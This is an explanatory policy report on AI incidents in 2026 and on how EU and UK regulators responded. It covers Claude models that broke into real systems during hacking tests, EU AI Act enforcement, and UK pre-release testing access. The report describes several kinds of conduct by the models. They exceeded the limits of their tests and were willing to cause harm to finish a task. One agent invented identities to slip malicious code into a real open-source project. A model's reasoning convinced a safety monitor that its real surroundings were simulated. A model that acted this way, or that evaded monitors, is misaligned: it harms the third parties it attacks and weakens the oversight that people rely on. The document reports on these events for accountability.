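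Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its staff had since rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that Claude tended to explain away signs that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a task.

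Mythos 5 behaved worst, stopping only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated test based on the incidents, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

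The new explanation matters to a regulator because Anthropic can correct a faulty test environment, but a tendency in the model may carry over into the product. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, since customers don't normally order Claude to carry out a cyber-attack. It also found that the filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But it conceded that its pre-release checks, which are the kind the AI Act relies on, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

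### The Commission's questions

The Commission first reacted on 31 July, when senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The officials could not yet compel anyone to describe those tools.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He described supervision before August as "very cooperative". He wrote that providers of models with systemic risk, a group that includes Anthropic, received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

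Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that week what officials wanted to know. Her later speeches grouped the questions under three topics:

- **Security.** How do companies stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model? This covers buildings as well as computers. In October Virkkunen added the question of whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.
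- **External evaluation.** How much access do outside evaluators get, and what do companies do with their safety recommendations?
- **Monitoring of use.** How do companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release?

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Researchers could not find a summary for six Claude models, so Anthropic may have been among the companies contacted, but no source names it as a recipient.

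In August Virkkunen named no companies, and Anthropic did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request. On 9 October she told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that day. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

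She listed the three topics the same day in a speech to the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. On 14 October she repeated them in Dublin and said that the office "has started enforcing these rules", but again named no companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both speeches.

It is unclear when Anthropic received its first request. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October. Inside IT treats OpenAI and Anthropic as newly named recipients of the requests the Commission had already confirmed. Anthropic may have received general questions in August and specific ones later, or a single request that became public in October.

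Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office sent its formal requests because it found these insufficient, according to Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin and by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Neither summary lists the documents or explains what they lacked.

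There was good reason not to rely on Anthropic's first account, though it was detailed and seems to have been honest. Within six weeks the company had found an incident it had missed and withdrawn its main explanation. A formal request could not have produced a transcript Anthropic hadn't found, but the risk of a fine for an incomplete answer gives a company a stronger reason to search widely before it replies.

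### The questions of November

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur in which a Commission spokesperson listed the subjects. Officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. They also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

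Anthropic had already answered some of this in public. It had reported four incidents in its own tests. At the end of August it had described a new filter that monitors tests in real time, blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and alerts a person. It had also paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and resumed them only after setting conditions for those organisations.

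Those organisations now have to keep the test environment off the internet by default, check this before every evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it continuously. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its target often tries another way. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits. The conditions are sensible after what happened, but they also give Anthropic more say over how outsiders test its models, which is relevant to the AI Office's questions about external evaluation.

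Anthropic's own research also supports the concern about monitoring. The company had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried them on the transcripts of the first three incidents, they caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated convinced the monitor. The new real-time filters caught this behaviour reliably.

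Anthropic had published nothing useful about where the incidents had affected the EU. It had withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations involved. The number of organisations broken into also does not indicate how many were affected, because the software that Mythos 5 put online ran on 15 systems.

On 6 December Stanciuc wrote that Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. People familiar with the matter said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received".

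### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Constantin reported that, according to lawyers, the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Soares (2026) had found similar doubts among legal experts in September, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Three days before that article, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, so whether the exemption applies now matters to at least three of the largest developers.

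Anthropic can argue that the Act's exemption for testing covers all four incidents, because they happened in tests that it regularly runs before releasing a model. One of the four models was for internal research, so in that case the company can also say that it had placed nothing on the market. The exemption has a sensible purpose. Anthropic found these incidents because it looked for them, and a company that expects a penalty for whatever goes wrong in a test has a reason to test less or to avoid looking through its old transcripts.

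The opposing argument is that the possible offence lies in the risk assessment rather than the test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If Anthropic put Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, on sale in Europe without adequately assessing its risks, doing so broke Article 55, and the exemption for earlier tests would not protect it.

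Anthropic's admission that its checks gave no warning would be useful evidence for the Commission, but not conclusive. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and even a careful developer can miss something. Anthropic wrote that it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The Commission would have to argue that a competent developer should have thought of one, even though OpenAI and Google had apparently been caught unprepared too.

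The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about how a system performs. This seems to include only tests deliberately run in the real world. Claude acted on real systems, but Anthropic had meant to run a simulation. AISI's test of Mythos 5, with internet access switched on, comes closer to the definition, but a British government body ran it.

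Some statements suggest that the Act applies at an earlier stage than the lawyers think, though they cannot change what the law covers. A Commission spokesman said in April that the duty to assess risk covered services that might never be offered in Europe, and Stan's article describes a power to evaluate models before release.

The Commission has a much stronger case over models that Anthropic went on to sell than over the research model, and its case is stronger still for the period after 24 July. From that day, Anthropic knew that a model on sale in Europe had behaved this way without its usual safeguards. Anthropic then had to consider that behaviour when managing the model's risks, wherever it had first appeared. Anthropic would reply that it did so promptly, and its August and September posts are good evidence of that.

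Another difficulty is that Anthropic would probably object to a fine for conduct before 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission says it has received an answer from Anthropic, so the company has not used the exemption to avoid replying altogether.

### What signing the Code changed

As a signatory, Anthropic had already promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. If the July incidents qualified, the five days ran from 24 July, when Anthropic identified them, to 29 July, the day before it told the public.

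The incidents may not have qualified. The harm has to be serious, and Anthropic could argue that a brief intrusion into a few companies did not cause serious harm. But the Code covers a model from development to retirement, so "Claude was still in testing" is a weaker excuse under the Code than under the Act. Since Anthropic had promised to report serious incidents, it would have been wise to report these and argue about definitions afterwards.

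It is not publicly known whether Anthropic notified the AI Office. In its July post, the company said it had notified Irregular, the affected organisations, and the operators of the site where Mythos 5 had put its software. It did not list the AI Office, but such reports are confidential, so Anthropic may have made one without mentioning it. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act.

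The Code also covers all three topics of the August requests, so they fit the Commission's promise to check signatories mainly on whether they follow the Code. Mätzler wrote that the AI Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, so officials seem to be using it as the standard for all providers.

Signing the Code evidently did not spare Anthropic from formal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left some providers out of its security request because it already had a very close dialogue with them. She did not mention the Code as a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies she later named, had both signed it. The Chinese recipients probably had not, since neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just disclosed break-ins by their models, which is a more obvious reason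 to question them than whether they had signed.

Any benefit to Anthropic may come later, as a smaller fine. But officials can also compare the company's replies with the Code's detailed list of promises.

### What has become public

The Commission has disclosed the subjects of its questions, named two recipients and said that both replied. It has not published the replies or said whether Claude broke into any organisation in the EU. Nearly all the public evidence about the incidents comes from Anthropic.

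METR may add to that evidence. Anthropic agreed by contract to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. The AI Office is not known to have had access this deep but, unlike METR, it can seek a fine if Anthropic misleads it.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow up its requests with every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify test results and the use of computing power. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported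 the letter.

According to the letter, AI systems had already attacked European computer systems. Those systems did not necessarily include Claude. Muncaster reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and recent AI incidents, but the published account of the meeting lists only the topics.

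## September to December 2026: UK access is withheld and restored

Britain lost early access to Anthropic's models in September 2026, the same month that ENISA first received it. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models before release since June 2024, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. Six weeks later the British government announced that early access would continue.

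### A release for American organisations

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them for users Anthropic has vetted. AISI could try Fable 5.1 from launch day like any other customer, but this did not replace testing Mythos 5.1 before launch.

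The model was worth testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. AISI had been testing Claude for hidden sabotage since 2025 and could have given a second opinion.

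Other outsiders tested the model. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Three companies attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but got working attacks only by passing Fable 5.1's harmless-looking answers to a second model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working attacks. This is real scrutiny, but Anthropic hires such testers by contract, and none of them answers to a government.

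About a week after the release, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations had received it, and that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist more widely. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a more specific fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

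The government's public comments were mild. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic was known to have withheld from AISI since it began submitting models in June 2024. Three accounts overlooked Claude 3. ITPro and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, and the Financial Times called it the first time any major model had been kept from the institute before launch.

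### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

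The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That makes some sense for a model that is good at finding flaws, since anyone who has it can search American software for weaknesses. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The White House had asked to review the model first, not to ban AISI from testing it. But AISI's fuller tests take weeks, so if the American review ends shortly before launch, AISI gets the model too late for its findings to affect the launch.

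The request was part of a wider change in American policy. On 4 August the administration met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review of advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The review would apply only to closed models, such as Anthropic's, which their developers keep under tight control. CNBC's sources said the government also had to approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes, though the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The administration did not publish its framework for AI security, and Semafor reported in September that organisations on the left and the right had written to ask for it.

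Anthropic may have launched a second Claude model without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the model as Claude Opus 5.5 and counts it as the second in a month that the company had declined to submit. Anthropic launched it on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The evidence for Opus 5.5 is much weaker than for Mythos 5.1. Kelly relied on Politico's account of the White House request, neither company answered ITPro's questions, and no British official is known to have said that AISI did not get this model.

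### Why Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and officials in both countries described the White House request. But nobody has confirmed that the request caused the exclusion.

Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence of a link. In passages that Stan quotes, the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The US government evidently had a say in who could use the model. But these passages are about access after the release and don't explain why a long-standing tester could not have the model before it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported only that the company appeared to have complied with the request so far.

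Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House issued its instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so AISI would have needed pre-release access in August. Either the White House issued the instruction earlier than Butcher says, or Anthropic acted before receiving it. The official's remark about a policy for every new model makes the earlier date more likely.

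It is also hard to see a consistent American policy in which models AISI could test. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations too. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra in time, or they may have worried more about Anthropic's model.

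Anthropic could also have had its own reason to withhold access. In August AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests in response, and its review of AISI's transcripts was still pending on 10 September. The pause might have delayed AISI's access to a new model, but it would not explain why comparable American organisations got Mythos 5.1, if the Financial Times is right that they did.

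Anthropic most likely held the model back because the US government wanted it to, or because the company expected the government to object. Anthropic could legally have refused a request. But it had already lost two products for nearly three weeks because of an export order in June, and it still needed the government's cooperation to offer Mythos to more customers.

### Access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

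Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles that had brought together ministers and technology executives. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government is known to have published any terms.

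Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, so the interruption in its access to Anthropic's models lasted about six weeks.

Anthropic announced its next major release on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The models' system card has a section on testing by AISI, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card published two days later. Anthropic publishes its system cards at release, so AISI almost certainly had access to the model before launch. The two versions again share an underlying model, so AISI's results bear on Fable 5.2 as well. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, which suggests that AISI tested, as it had with Claude in 2025, whether the model would act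 against its developers' intentions.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Yes |
| Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, but unconfirmed |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly |

### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the exclusion that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models. He wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. His objection still applies after the October reversal, because AISI has access only as long as the companies and the US government allow it.

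A British law would help, but perhaps less than Newton-Rex hopes. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there, though it could have covered Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model. If the US government forbade a company to hand over a model that the British government required, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market, and it would probably stay out. Compulsory testing would work best against a company that hadn't made the effort, as seems to have happened with Claude 3.

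The EU's experience in September also suggests that a law is not enough by itself. The Commission already had its enforcement powers, yet ENISA got only the older Mythos 5. The Commission is not known to have used those powers to demand Mythos 5.1, so it is still unclear whether they would have worked.

Britain has not gone nearly as far as the EU. By mid-November, Labour had still not kept its promise of compulsory testing, and the plans the Telegraph reported in October were much narrower. According to Butcher, the government intended to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Ministers would learn more about past attacks, but AISI would not get any models to test.

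Narayan was also preparing to say that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Trump thought American developers should largely police themselves, so a British testing law could well have reopened the dispute over access that Narayan had just settled.

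Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more exclusions whatever Britain did. The Next Web quotes him as calling this one "just the start of what is to come". He thought it "unserious" for British AI strategy to rely on AISI for more than the next two years. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reversal a month later shows that British lobbying can still work, but it also supports McBride's main point because Washington controlled the decision.

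Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that the country might get American software earlier without it. The official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason, and no other official is known to have mentioned speech.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain's position. He called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. Testing by CAISI alone would be weaker and would not make American users safer.

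Washington seems to have had a policy of withholding models from AISI, even if it applied the policy unevenly, and the British government got it changed. In early September, The Next Web reasonably raised the possibility that the withholding of one model was a single decision, noting that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before. It proposed watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI. Two weeks later a White House official described the practice as a policy, which made the single-decision view much harder to defend. Anthropic then submitted Mythos 5.2 to AISI.

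Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that AISI should rely less on early access and help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. Several national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and it could become the standard tool. AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's present remit and need a political decision.

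They also suggest working with the research agency ARIA to research verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Britain could do most of this without access to an unreleased model, so it is a sensible precaution. But it is a poor substitute for access, because better software or certification would not have given ministers their own measurement of Mythos Preview in April.

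### What METR got

While AISI was shut out, Anthropic promised much deeper access to a private American organisation. On 9 September, alongside the news about AISI, Semafor reported that Anthropic would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The institute was evidently METR, which Anthropic had engaged to investigate its own incidents.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, three days after Narayan's speech, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

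AISI's agreement with Anthropic is not public, but in 2025 the two organisations described access mainly to unreleased models and their safeguards. METR's staff should also be able to see how Anthropic uses its models internally, which is hard to learn by testing a model from outside.

In early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This gave outside critics a figure that did not come from the company, and Mowshowitz cited it when he objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds for automated research.

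METR also seems to have a stronger right to publish than the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in 2025. In practice AISI has still published awkward results, including its August report on Mythos 5.

Unlike METR, AISI can compare test results with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and its findings go directly to ministers who can act on them. But AISI belongs to a foreign government, which is why the White House request affected it. METR, which is American, tested Mythos 5.1 before release while AISI waited.

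METR's position is still weaker than Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners suggests. Examiners have legal powers and a bank can't turn them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. In Europe, the AI Office has legal powers over Anthropic, but it is not known to have anyone working inside the company.
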